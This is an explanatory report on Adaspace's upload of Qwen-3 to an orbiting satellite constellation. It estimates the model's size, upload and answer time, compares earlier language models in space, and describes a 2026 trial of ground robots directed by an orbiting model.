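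Even so, there is little reason to doubt the run took place. Companies that apply to list in Hong Kong can face legal penalties for false statements in their documents, and Adaspace names both the model and the month. Getting a few answers from a language model in orbit is also a modest claim for satellites built to run AI. It is less clear how capable the model was and how well it performed. As of late April 2026, Abdul Rahim could not point to any specific practical use of Qwen-3 in orbit.

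## How the model could be uploaded and answer within two minutes

Adaspace left out some details about its Qwen-3 model, but an outsider can still narrow down its size because the model had to reach the satellite by radio, fit into the satellite's memory and finish an answer within two minutes. The calculation needs several assumed values, some of which affect the result much more than others.

### Eight sizes and two modes

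Alibaba's Qwen Team released Qwen-3 in eight sizes, described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Six are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of theirs for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | all 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB |
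| Qwen3-1.7B | all 1.7 billion | 3.4 GB | 0.9 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | all 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | all 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen3-14B | all 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 of 30.5 billion | 61 GB | 15 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | all 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 of 235 billion | 470 GB | 118 GB |

These figures cover only the parameters. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also contain the scaling factors for converting the compressed numbers back, and often keep a few layers at higher precision.

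The key-value cache comes on top. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with eight key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value for each token. Assuming 128 numbers in each key and each value, at 16 bits per number, one token takes

36 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes, or about 0.15 megabytes.

A short exchange of 2,000 tokens needs only 0.3 gigabytes of cache. At 32,768 tokens, the cache takes 4.8 gigabytes, more than the 4-bit model.

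In a dense model, every token passes through one large block of parameters in each layer, the feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts. A small gating network scores the experts for each token, sends the token to those with the highest scores and combines their results. Both of Qwen-3's mixture-of-experts models have 128 experts per layer and use eight of them for each token. The smaller of the two is Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a later version of it has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token.

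The chip therefore reads only about a ninth of this model's parameters to generate each token, but all of them must stay in memory because the next token may need different experts. Chen and colleagues report that Mixtral-8×7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, needs about 96 gigabytes although most of its experts are idle at any moment. On a satellite, Qwen3-30B-A3B would take up as much memory as a dense model with 30 billion parameters, but could in principle generate text almost as fast as one with 3 billion. The Qwen Team found that its mixture-of-experts models performed about as well as dense models with five times as many active parameters.

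All eight models can also work in either of two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning in a marked block before answering. The operator can turn this off with a setting that inserts an empty block, after which the model has learned to answer directly. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller models acquired both modes by training on the flagship models' outputs. Even the smallest Qwen-3 can therefore spend a long time thinking, but the operator can limit this with a thinking budget, a maximum number of tokens for the reasoning. In the Qwen Team's tests, a larger budget consistently improved results.

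Adaspace could also have used Qwen3-2507, an update that Qwen published about three months after the first release. It has separate thinking and non-thinking models, each available with 4 billion, 30 billion or 235 billion parameters. If Adaspace used one of these, it set the mode when it chose which file to upload.

### Sending the model up

Take Qwen3-8B at 4 bits as an example. Its 4 gigabytes are 32 billion bits, and dividing by the speed of the uplink gives the transmission time. If a usable pass lasts eight minutes, the upload looks like this at four assumed speeds:

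| Assumed uplink speed | Data per pass | Transmission time | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 60 MB | 8.9 hours | 67 |
| 10 megabits per second | 600 MB | 53 minutes | 7 |
| 100 megabits per second | 6 GB | 5.3 minutes | 1 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 60 GB | 32 seconds | 1 |

With one ground station and four to six passes a day, the upload would take 12 to 17 days on the slowest link, at 1 megabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, it would finish on the second day. The third speed is at the top of the range Lin and colleagues give for radio links on small satellites. Uplinks are often much slower than downlinks because satellites receive short commands and send back large images, so 1 to 10 megabits per second is a cautious assumption. A gigabit per second would require an unusually capable radio station or a laser.

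A slow uplink favors a small model. At 1 megabit per second, Qwen3-0.6B needs five passes and could arrive in about a day, while Qwen3-32B at 4 bits needs 267 passes, or six to ten weeks. At 10 megabits per second, uploading the same 32B model would be tedious but feasible, taking 27 passes within a week.

The group's laser links could shorten the wait. Operators could send a different part of the file to each satellite as it passed over the station, then collect the parts on one satellite by laser in under a second. This was probably not possible in November 2025, since the Hangzhou government reported a working network only in February 2026.

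An upload that spans several passes has to resume where it stopped. Operators usually split the file into numbered packets. The satellite records which packets have arrived, and on the next pass it transmits a list of the missing ones so that the ground station sends only those.

Each packet carries a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from the contents. The satellite repeats the calculation and discards any packet whose result doesn't match. If one bit in a billion were still wrong after the radio's error correction, the 4-gigabyte file would contain about 32 wrong bits. The station would have to resend at most about 32 of the file's 4 million 1,000-byte packets, which takes a fraction of a second. Without the check, the errors would stay in the model. A wrong bit in a scaling factor would be especially harmful, because a whole group of parameters shares that factor.

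Once the file is complete, the satellite calculates a longer checksum over all of it and compares this with the one from the ground. A digital signature can show that the file came from the operator. The onboard software then loads the model and gives it a test question with a known answer. A careful operator keeps the previous version in storage until the new one passes the test, so the satellite can return to the old one after a crash.

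The program that runs the model may also need an update. Qwen-3's layers differ slightly from those of the earlier Qwen2 because the Qwen Team removed one set of constants and added a step that keeps certain values in a stable range. A program written only for the older design would not run Qwen-3 correctly. Since Qwen-3 came out so close to the launch, Adaspace may well have had to send new software with the model. A complete container with a chip maker's software libraries can take up several gigabytes, as much as the compressed model, so reusing the libraries already on board would save many passes.

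### Where the two minutes go

Radio transmission takes up almost none of the two minutes. The signal takes at most about 7 milliseconds to travel each way. At 1 megabit per second, a 500-byte question takes another 4 milliseconds to send, and a 1,000-token answer, at roughly four bytes per token, takes 32 milliseconds.

Queuing can take much longer. Ground software has to turn the question into a command, the satellite's main computer has to pass it to the AI computer, and another task may be running there. Ten seconds for all of this is a guess, and it could easily take several times longer.

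The model's loading time depends on how fast the satellite can read its permanent storage. At 1 gigabyte per second, a 4-gigabyte model loads into memory in 4 seconds and a 16-gigabyte model in 16 seconds. At a quarter of that speed, they take 16 and 64 seconds. If the model then stays in memory, loading delays only the first answer.

An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6 trillion operations to read a 100-token question, which takes less than a second on a chip that performs a few trillion operations per second. Most of the remaining time is spent writing the answer, and memory speed limits how fast the model can do that.

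A reasonable assumption for memory speed is 200 gigabytes per second. Adaspace rates its fourth-generation computer at 248 TOPS, the same rating that a data sheet from NVIDIA (2023) gives for the Jetson AGX Orin Industrial, a compact computing module with 64 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 204.8 gigabytes per second. The match is fairly specific, because NVIDIA's *Step into the Future of Industrial-Grade Edge AI* rates the ordinary version at 275 TOPS. The industrial version tolerates a wider range of temperatures and corrects memory errors, both useful on a satellite. Three such modules would also match the fifth generation's rating, although a different chip could produce the same figures.

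With a memory bandwidth of 200 gigabytes per second, a 4-gigabyte model can generate at most 50 tokens per second, and a 16-gigabyte model about 12. Three modules would not automatically triple these speeds, because each has its own memory. They could answer three questions at once, or share one model and spend some of the time exchanging data.

If queuing, loading, reading the prompt and returning the answer take 20 seconds in total, 100 seconds are left for writing the answer. Real systems run below their maximum speed, so the table gives the number of tokens at half and at a fifth of that speed.

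| Model and precision | Ceiling, tokens per second | Tokens in 100 seconds at half speed | Tokens in 100 seconds at a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | 100 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 bits | 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3-14B, 4 bits | 29 | 1,400 | 570 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 bits | 12 | 600 | 250 |
| Qwen3-32B, 4 bits | 12 | 600 | 250 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4 bits | 121 | 6,000 | 2,400 |

A 300-token answer is one or two paragraphs of English. Every model in the table can generate that in time at half speed, but at a fifth of full speed the two 16-gigabyte models take slightly too long.

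Thinking mode lengthens response times considerably. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, Qwen3-8B at 4 bits needs 52 seconds at half speed and 130 seconds at one-fifth speed. At half speed, Qwen3-14B needs 91 seconds and Qwen3-32B needs about three and a half minutes. A thinking budget can prevent overruns. At 25 tokens per second, for example, a budget of up to 2,200 reasoning tokens leaves time for a 300-token answer within 100 seconds.

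The whole exchange also has to fit into one pass for the answer to return promptly. An eight-minute pass has room for four consecutive two-minute tasks, which would be enough for the "several" that Adaspace reported. If the two minutes covered all the tasks together, as Xinhua's wording allows, the model is much less likely to have been one of the large dense ones. At 4 bits and half speed, three answers of 300 tokens each would take 36 seconds with Qwen3-8B and 144 seconds with Qwen3-32B.

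### Speeds measured on similar hardware

*EdgeReasoning* (2025) describes tests of how close one such module, the Jetson AGX Orin, comes to the limit. The tests used 150 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Correct answers | Time per question | Tokens per second | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 0.6 s | 7.2 | 26 J |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 2.5 s | 6.6 | 78 J |
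| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 61.7% | 143.3 s | 7.8 | 4,205 J |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 38.3% | 45.0 s | 9.3 | 404 J |

The last two models learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, so they behave much like Qwen-3 in thinking mode. The 8-billion-parameter version wrote about 1,100 tokens per question and took 143 seconds, which is over two minutes even without queuing or loading. It scored less than one percentage point higher than Qwen2.5-7B, a difference of one or two answers out of 150, while Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.6 seconds. Reasoning would probably help more with harder problems in mathematics or programming, but Adaspace had little reason to turn on thinking mode for simple questions.

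If the 8-billion-parameter models ran at 16 bits, which their speed suggests, they reached between half and two thirds of the ceiling. Compressed models often reach a smaller share of theirs. *T-SAR* (2025) reports 16.8 tokens per second on the same module for an 8-billion-parameter model whose parameters take only three values. That model needs less than 2 bits per parameter, so its ceiling is around 100 tokens per second and it reached about a sixth of that.

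Poorly matched software can waste even more. In a forum post, *Jetson Orin + vLLM Qwen3-0.6B quantized models*, a user reported only 23 to 26 tokens per second from the smallest Qwen-3 on an AGX Orin, whether at 16, 8 or 4 bits. A different program ran it at 42 tokens per second on the module's CPU alone. One user's report is weak evidence about the hardware, but it shows how much speed an engineering team can gain or lose after choosing a model.

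Mixture-of-experts models also run well below the speed that memory would allow. Jetson AI Lab's *Qwen3.5 35B-A3B* gives 25.2 tokens per second on the AGX Orin for a successor to Qwen3-30B-A3B with 3 billion active parameters, about a fifth of that limit at 4 bits. At that rate, the model can still produce 2,500 tokens in 100 seconds. In *Jetson AGX Thor + vLLM (26.02)*, a user measured 81 tokens per second for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 45 for Llama 3.1 8B, both at 4 bits, on Thor, a newer Jetson module. The mixture-of-experts model was almost twice as fast as Llama, a dense model about a quarter of its size.

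A mixture-of-experts model saves less energy than its number of active parameters suggests. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compares two small models on a Jetson limited to 15 watts, a realistic allowance for a small satellite. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active, used 0.96 joules per token. The dense Llama 3.2 1B has a similar number of active parameters but used less than half as much energy, 0.45 joules per token.

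On smaller modules, memory is the first limit on which model can run. *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) simulated a satellite with a 16-gigabyte Jetson Orin NX, which could support only a 2-billion-parameter model for images and text. That model answered 55.9% of questions about satellite images correctly, compared with 68.0% for a 7-billion-parameter version too large for the module. Quantization can make larger models fit. In *Interactive Satellite Autonomous Data Analysis and Diagnosis via Low-Cost Reasoning Payload* (2025), Lin, Huang and colleagues put a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on a 16-gigabyte processor intended for a small satellite that diagnoses its own faults. The model would need 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it can only fit in compressed form.

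### Energy and interruptions

The larger reasoning model used 4,205 joules per question, or about 1.2 watt-hours. A small satellite with 10 to 100 watt-hours available for AI could answer between 8 and 85 such questions before recharging. Without the long reasoning, a 300-token answer takes 0.15 watt-hours at the 1.84 joules per token given in *T-SAR*, so energy is hardly a constraint on a short demonstration.

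Interruptions are a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues ran a small Qwen3-VL model on two satellites and recorded how long the onboard computers could work before a shutdown. The averages were 36 and 42 seconds in two records from the first satellite, and 122 and 108 seconds in two from the second. At 25 tokens per second, a direct answer of 300 tokens takes 12 seconds and would usually finish in time. Adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning raises the total to 52 seconds, and a shutdown on the first satellite would often cut the answer off.

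The OrbitWeaver software saves the intermediate result after each layer while the model processes an image. During prefill, it divides the input into chunks of tokens and the model into groups of layers, and saves each time a group finishes processing a chunk. During decode, it saves the cache every few tokens, because saving after every token would slow the model too much. After a restart, it schedules reads of the saved data so that the chip can resume computing before everything has arrived.

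Saving added less than 5% to running time and energy use, but restarting was a larger problem. In a ground test with 64,000-token inputs, increasing the restart time from 5 to 25 seconds made some requests take more than five times as long, because recovery took up most of each short working period.

Huang and colleagues sent 25 requests to each of the two satellites in orbit, each request with 32,000 tokens of input and 64 tokens of output. Over 72 hours, 91 shutdowns interrupted 41 of the 50 requests, but the software completed all 50. In a comparison run without saved progress, the model started over after each shutdown and was still processing its input in the third working period.

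Those requests needed far more computation than a typed question. Even a model of 2 billion parameters could process only eight images in a three-minute session. Qwen-3's language models accept only text, and a question of 100 tokens is 320 times shorter than the inputs in that trial. If a shutdown interrupts an answer, the computer can save the words generated so far, then process them again with the question in about a second. But it must first restart and reload the model, which could take much of the two minutes.

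### Which sizes are plausible

Qwen3-235B-A22B is very unlikely to be the model on the satellite. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 118 gigabytes, almost twice the memory of the assumed module, and uploading it at 10 megabits per second would take 196 passes. A satellite with three modules might just hold it, but Adaspace would have had to split it among them and would surely have advertised a model of that size.

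Qwen3-32B, quantized to 4 bits, could run if the computer has 64 gigabytes of memory, but only for short answers with thinking mode off. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about the same memory and generates text much faster, so it is the better candidate. If the satellites have only the 8 to 32 gigabytes that Lin and colleagues consider typical, either model would barely fit or not fit at all.

At 4 bits, the models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters fit comfortably on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory or more. Qwen3-8B is the best guess, because the satellites launched with another 8-billion-parameter model and their designers must have planned for one that large. At 4 bits, it could be uploaded in seven passes over a modest uplink and write a direct answer in well under a minute. A smaller model would have been easier to upload and run, and Adaspace has published nothing that rules one out.

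The parameter count, which Alibaba includes in each model's name, would identify which Qwen3 model was uploaded. Neither the file size nor the answer speed would be enough by itself to identify it. A 16-gigabyte file could contain Qwen3-8B at 16 bits per parameter or Qwen3-32B at 4 bits, and either could generate at most about 12 tokens per second.

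## Whether Qwen-3 was the first general-purpose model in orbit

Language models were running in space more than a year before Adaspace uploaded Qwen-3, so the company's claim to a first depends on its exact wording. Wang Yabo claimed the first upload of a general-purpose model to satellites already in operation. China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026) gives the destination as "an operational satellite constellation". The word "constellation" matters because one of Qwen-3's closest rivals ran on a single satellite.

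Qwen-3 was not the first AI model in orbit, whether or not it was the first general-purpose one. Adaspace itself launched a satellite with AI on board in December 2018, and the European satellite Φ-sat-1 used a neural network to discard cloudy pictures (Du, Del Prete and colleagues, 2025, *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*).

The South China Morning Post nevertheless used this version in its headline, *Alibaba's Qwen-3 becomes world's first AI model to operate in orbit*. The web address that ForkLog links to contains the same words, so "world's first" was in the original headline. The address doesn't show whether the paper later softened this to "one of world's first", because it normally stays the same when editors rewrite a headline.

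### Language models on the space station

The earliest well-documented case is from July 2024, sixteen months before Qwen-3. The American consulting firm Booz Allen uploaded a language model to the International Space Station, where it ran on Spaceborne Computer-2, a machine that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had adapted from commercial hardware. A company spokesperson said the system was fully operational on 11 July, according to GovExec's *Generative AI tool is deployed aboard the International Space Station* (2024). Booz Allen announced the run on 1 August and said the model was "believed to be the first one deployed in space". HPE uses almost the same cautious wording in its history of the computer.

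The system was meant to help astronauts find information in instruction manuals and operating documents. Booz Allen's *Deploying a Large Language Model in Space* describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. To save power, the engineers used an inverted index, which lists the texts containing each word, instead of the more usual vector database, which compares texts using long lists of numbers that represent their meaning and needs more computing. Booz Allen developed the application in eight weeks, compressed it and packaged it in a software container.

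After the upload, the team ran the experiment four times with new questions during a single command window, the period in which it could send instructions to the computer. The responses were repeatable, as Via Satellite (2024) also reported, based on the company's announcement. Booz Allen did not publish the questions, the answers, or the model's name or size. The evidence that the model answered well is therefore as weak as it is for Qwen-3, but HPE, which runs the host computer, confirms that the run took place.

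In April 2025, Booz Allen and Meta tested a second system, Space Llama, on the same computer. It used a version of Meta's openly released Llama 3.2 that they had fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular use, and it could read images as well as text. Reim reports in *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station* that a test on 24 April found it "fully functional". The companies rated it at level 8 on the nine-level scale space agencies use for a technology's maturity.

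Booz Allen and Meta did not explain in their joint announcement how Space Llama reached the station. Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, two months after Booz Allen's first model ran on Spaceborne Computer-2, so the new model must have reached orbit after the computer, either over the station's data link or on a storage device in a cargo ship.

### Earlier models on free-flying satellites

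The station is an easier place to run a model than a small satellite because it has a crew, large solar panels and a fast connection to the ground through satellites in much higher orbits. A stricter definition of "first" would count only models on free-flying satellites, which operate on their own.

Adaspace's test on XSD-15 in September 2024 is the earliest candidate. The company began testing the day after launch, so the model was almost certainly on board at liftoff. Adaspace calls the test a world first in its company history, but in the summary of its Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX) listing document, it claims only that the satellite was China's first built for large AI models.

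JigonGPT is a stronger rival because its developers uploaded it after the satellite's launch. *The Intelligent Machine Center has developed a space-based large-scale model* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, describes how they added an image-reading component to Aquila, a language model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They then cut the combined model from 1.02 billion parameters to 0.23 billion, partly by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model scored 5.2% lower at interpreting satellite images.

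A ground station then sent JigonGPT to the satellite Dongfang Huiyan Gaofen-01 in twelve separate uploads. The team wrote software that could handle files of up to 1,024 megabytes and resume a transfer after the connection broke. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would be 460 megabytes, or about 38 megabytes per upload. At that rate, a 4-gigabyte Qwen3-8B would need about 104 uploads, which would take 17 to 26 days at four to six passes a day. Adaspace must have had a faster connection, used a smaller model or spent several weeks on the upload.

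*China Launches First Space-Based Large AI Model* (Zhang, 2025) is unclear about when JigonGPT reached orbit. It describes the model as launched with the satellite, which went up on 3 February 2024, but it also reports in mid-May 2025 that the model had been in orbit for more than 140 days. The satellite had been in orbit for about 467 days by then, so the lower figure supports the institute's account of a later upload.

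Counting back 140 days from the institute's statement of 14 May puts JigonGPT in orbit by 25 December 2024 at the latest. In the same statement, the institute also said the model had been in orbit for "over 100 days" by 10 May, which would allow a date as late as 30 January 2025. Even on the later date, JigonGPT was on its satellite nine months before Qwen-3.

### Starcloud-1 and the question of timing

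The American start-up Starcloud launched its first satellite, Starcloud-1, on 2 November 2025, the same month as the Qwen-3 run. It was one of 18 payloads on a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket, according to Payload's *Space Station, Data Center Tech Launches on Bandwagon-4*. The satellite is about the size of a dorm-room refrigerator and carries one NVIDIA H100. If Adaspace's ratings count 8-bit operations, that chip has more than 2.5 times the computing power of the strongest satellite in the first group.

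Starcloud-1 ran Gemma, Google's family of openly released language models, and sent its answers back to the ground. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* reported this in the same week as CNBC. CNBC also reported in its headline that Starcloud had trained a model in space, which Starcloud dates to December 2025, so the reports on Gemma must have come out in December at the earliest. The run itself could have taken place at any time after the launch.

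Starcloud also says that in December its satellite became the first to run "a version of Gemini", Google's main family of models. Chen and colleagues list the Gemini run separately from Gemma, but Starcloud may mean Gemma, which Google developed from the same research as Gemini.

Starcloud trained nanoGPT, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Starcloud calls its satellite the first spacecraft to train a language model, and none of the earlier cases involved training in orbit. The trained parameters did not exist at launch, although the program and training text may have been on board. Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, congratulated Starcloud on the "First LLM contact from space", but Booz Allen had received answers from its model on the station well over a year earlier.

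It is less clear whether Gemma was installed before launch or uploaded afterwards. The unnamed expert in Guan's report said Starcloud's satellite launched with the open model already aboard, whereas Adaspace uploaded its model to orbit. Starcloud's own account of the satellite does not describe the installation, so this contrast rests on a remark by one person at the seminar where Adaspace announced its run. The same expert said Starcloud announced a working model in November, which fits the date of the launch better than that of the published results.

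Adaspace has not given the day of the Qwen-3 run, and Starcloud has not given the day of its first Gemma run, so nobody outside the companies can establish which came first. Starcloud published first, and Adaspace waited until late January.

### Was uploading a model new?

Adaspace's case depends on the upload, which would let an operator replace an outdated model. On this view, Starcloud's faster chip matters less than Adaspace's ability to send a large model over a low-bandwidth radio link and run it on a computer that nobody can physically reach.

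This is a good argument for the value of uploading, but others had uploaded models before. Booz Allen uploaded its first model to a computer already on the station. JigonGPT is the best counterexample to Adaspace's claim because its developers uploaded it to a free-flying satellite through ordinary, interrupted contacts with the ground. They also built their transfer software to allow later updates to large models, the benefit that the expert at Adaspace's seminar saw in the Qwen-3 run.

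Operators had already updated smaller models on satellites. Du and colleagues cite ION-SCV 003, a satellite that took pictures and sent them down for people to label. Engineers retrained the model on these pictures and uploaded the new parameters. In the Qwen-3 run, by contrast, Adaspace uploaded a model once.

Du and colleagues also uploaded a model, and they checked it far more thoroughly than Adaspace is known to have checked Qwen-3. They uploaded it to IMAGIN-e, a computer and camera system by Thales Alenia Space and Microsoft that went to the space station in March 2024. Astronauts and ground teams had installed the system on an outside platform by August. Its computer has 16 ordinary processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and no AI chip.

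The model was a compressed version of Prithvi, a 300-million-parameter model for analyzing satellite images. Prithvi is a foundation model, meaning it learned from a large and varied collection of data and can serve many tasks. For each new task, engineers add only a small part, called a head. Du and colleagues compressed Prithvi by training a smaller model on images with three quarters of their area hidden. The smaller model learned to match Prithvi's version of the missing parts. This reduced the file from 1.2 gigabytes to 73 megabytes, with little loss of accuracy on five tasks. Even at 1 megabit per second, a file of that size uploads in about ten minutes.

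In the first runs on the station, the computer came close to its temperature limit and shut down automatically, which had not happened in the laboratory. After the team reduced the number of active processor cores, all the experiments finished. A power fault had disabled the main imager, so the team uploaded test images and had the model look for clouds and floods in them.

They then checked that the model in orbit had the same structure and parameters as the copy on the ground. Its accuracy scores in orbit exactly matched those from a Raspberry Pi computer and from a ground replica of the IMAGIN-e computer. The underlying numbers differed only by tiny rounding errors.

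Matching results show that the computer in orbit calculated correctly, but not how well the model would handle new images. In a separate ground test with images from the Australian satellite Kanyini, the model correctly classified only about 40% of image tiles as cloudy or clear. After the team retrained the model's cloud-detection head on Kanyini images, it classified 97% correctly.

Du and colleagues do not say when their model ran in orbit, so it may have run before or after Qwen-3. They claim only the first use of a foundation model for satellite images on an Earth-observation system in space. That doesn't conflict with Adaspace's claim, because the satellite-image model cannot hold a conversation or write text.

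### What counts as general-purpose

A general-purpose language model can do tasks its developers did not choose in advance, such as translating a letter, writing a program or explaining a law. The version of Qwen-3 that Alibaba released fits this description, although it may have done only simple tasks on the satellite.

The space station's models had narrower uses. Booz Allen fine-tuned Space Llama to answer questions about space and blocked types of question it had not designed the system to answer. The firm claims this eliminated all false answers but gives no test results to support the claim. Space Llama could summarize technical documents, whereas the 2024 system mainly located sentences and displayed them word for word.

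However, a narrow application can contain a general-purpose model. If Booz Allen took an ordinary open model in 2024 and only connected it to a set of manuals, it uploaded a general-purpose model to a spacecraft sixteen months before Adaspace did. Knowing which model Booz Allen used would settle the question.

JigonGPT is also a borderline case. Its developers built it to interpret satellite images, but they also used it for Dongfang Xiaoji, a digital character with accounts on the Chinese social networks Weibo and Xiaohongshu. The character wrote posts and could interact with the public. But JigonGPT has only 0.23 billion parameters, less than half as many as the smallest Qwen-3, and the only published measure of its quality is for satellite images. It is reasonable to call it a specialized model with some ability to converse.

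The word "constellation" adds less than it seems to, because Qwen-3 may have run on only one of the twelve satellites. Dongfang Huiyan Gaofen-01 is also part of a planned constellation, as its first satellite. Qwen-3 was also not the first model on Adaspace's satellites, which had launched with an Earth observation model.

### Which wording holds

| Date | Model | Host | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
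| July 2024 | Booz Allen's unnamed language model | Space station | Uploaded |
| September 2024 | Adaspace's unnamed large model | XSD-15 | Almost certainly before launch |
| By January 2025, probably December 2024 | JigonGPT | Dongfang Huiyan Gaofen-01 | Uploaded in 12 parts |
| April 2025 | Space Llama | Space station | After the computer's arrival, method undisclosed |
| May 2025 | Earth-observation model with 8 billion parameters | Adaspace's first group | Before launch |
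| November 2025 | Qwen-3 | Adaspace's first group | Uploaded |
| November or December 2025 | Gemma | Starcloud-1 | Before launch, according to one unnamed expert |
| December 2025 | nanoGPT | Starcloud-1 | Trained in orbit |
| Between August 2024 and December 2025 | Compressed Prithvi | IMAGIN-e on the space station | Uploaded |

On this evidence, Qwen-3 was the first general-purpose language model known to have been uploaded from the ground to an operating satellite constellation. If the claim covered any satellite, and not only constellations, it would also depend on when and how Starcloud installed Gemma. If the model did not have to be general-purpose, JigonGPT would have a better claim, because its satellite was the first of a constellation. If the model did not have to be uploaded from the ground, Adaspace's own 2024 test would come first, provided its model was as general as the company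 now says.

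## April 2026: controlling robots on the ground from models in orbit

In March 2026, a person gave spoken commands, a language model on an Adaspace satellite determined the actions needed, and robots on Earth carried them out. A joint laboratory of Adaspace and Shanghai Jiao Tong University ran the experiment, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). On 3 April, Adaspace announced that the control system had passed all 19 tests in a CAICT examination.

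The Chinese technology site IT Home reported the trial on 16 March, citing Star Market Daily. China in Space's *AI Constellation Successfully Tasks Robots on Earth From Orbit* (2026) says the report described two robots, a two-legged humanoid and a four-legged one. Engineers had fitted both with stronger antennas to pick up signals from orbit. CGTN mentions only humanoids. Neither account gives the day of the trial, the make of the robots or the wording of any command, or explains how the company and the university divided the work.

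It is also unclear which model was used. CGTN refers to "onboard large language models" without naming them, while Developments Today's *Intelligence From Orbit* names Qwen-3. That is plausible because Qwen-3 had been on the first group of satellites since November, but Adaspace had also deployed ByteDance's UI-TARS in January. Qwen-3's language models accept only text, so if one of them was used, other software must have converted the speech to text first.

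### The 19 tests

Liu Jingjing, Adaspace's chief operating officer, announced the test results at a space computing conference in Beijing, according to GMT8 Press' *World's first! National Star Aerospace's silicon-based intelligent body uses space computing power* (2026). CAICT's report gives a pass rate of 100% and covers the whole route from the operator's command to the robot's report back.

The pass rate is the share of test-plan items passed, not the share of commands a robot carried out correctly. One item might be a hundred commands in a row or a single check that a message arrived. Adaspace has not published the items, the pass criteria or any measured delay. Even if each item had been one randomly chosen command, passing all 19 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%, at the 95% confidence level.

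The result is still better evidence than exists for the Qwen-3 run, because an outside institute examined the system. But CAICT is not neutral. It organized the conference with two Beijing government bodies, according to 凤凰网科技's *国星宇航一箭八星成功发射，“星算”计划02组卫星入轨* (2026), and its engineers publicly promote space computing.

### From spoken command to movement

The link between the model and the robots was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. An agent of this kind passes requests to a language model and acts on the replies, for example by starting other programs. The published accounts give the following sequence:

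1. The operator speaks a command, and OpenClaw sends it up to the satellite.
2. The model on the satellite interprets the command and writes a decision.
3. The satellite transmits the decision to the ground.
4. OpenClaw turns the decision into instructions for the robot.
5. The robot moves and reports its status.

For a command such as "go to the door and wait", the model needs the door's location and the movements the robot can perform. The message has to include this information, or the robot has to fill it in later. The model might then reply with three steps: walk forward four meters, turn left, stop. The robot's own software would calculate how to move each leg.

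CAICT calls the last step closed-loop feedback, but it is unclear whether the status report went to the operator, to OpenClaw or back to the model in orbit. The model could adjust its plan to an obstacle such as a closed door only if it received the report, and each correction would require another round trip between the ground and the satellite.

A robot could also send camera images or other sensor readings, which take up far more of the uplink than a sentence does. The accounts of the March trial mention only spoken commands. Adaspace has since tested sending video as a compact stream of tokens. Star Market Daily reported on 2 December 2026 that, in a joint trial with China Telecom's AI institute, a Star-Compute satellite had rebuilt high-definition video from such a stream and sent it to the ground. A similar method might let a robot send camera footage over a slow link.

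The time one round takes is unknown. Adaspace's only published time is the two-minute limit for a question to Qwen-3. At 25 tokens per second, a 50-token decision would take two seconds to generate, and queuing could easily take longer. A few seconds per round is a reasonable guess for a well-prepared system.

### What has to stay on the robot

A delay of a few seconds is short enough for choosing a robot's next task but far too long for keeping a legged robot balanced. Such a robot adjusts its motors hundreds of times a second, and the radio signal alone takes 3 to 13 milliseconds to go up and back. Even if the model responded instantly, the next adjustment would often be due before the signal returned.

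Collision avoidance must also stay on board, because a car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour covers 28 meters in two seconds and almost 1.7 kilometers in two minutes. Balance, steering, braking, obstacle detection and the emergency stop therefore need a computer in the machine itself. A model in orbit can set a vehicle's next destination, the area a drone should search or the order of a robot's jobs.

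This division of labor is probably similar to the one in the March trial, since the satellites sent down decisions, while OpenClaw and the robots handled the movements. Adaspace has not described the split in detail.

### Vehicles, drones and robots as customers

Adaspace calls such machines "silicon-based intelligent agents", and serving them is a core mission of the Star-Compute Project. Jiemian's *China firm outlines plan for space-based computing network for AI agents* notes that satellites have long carried computers to handle their own navigation and data, whereas Adaspace wants to offer a shared computing platform. The March trial was an early version of that service. CGTN describes the trial as the first "AI Token-calling" service in space, in which a user on the ground sends a request and receives the tokens a model generates.

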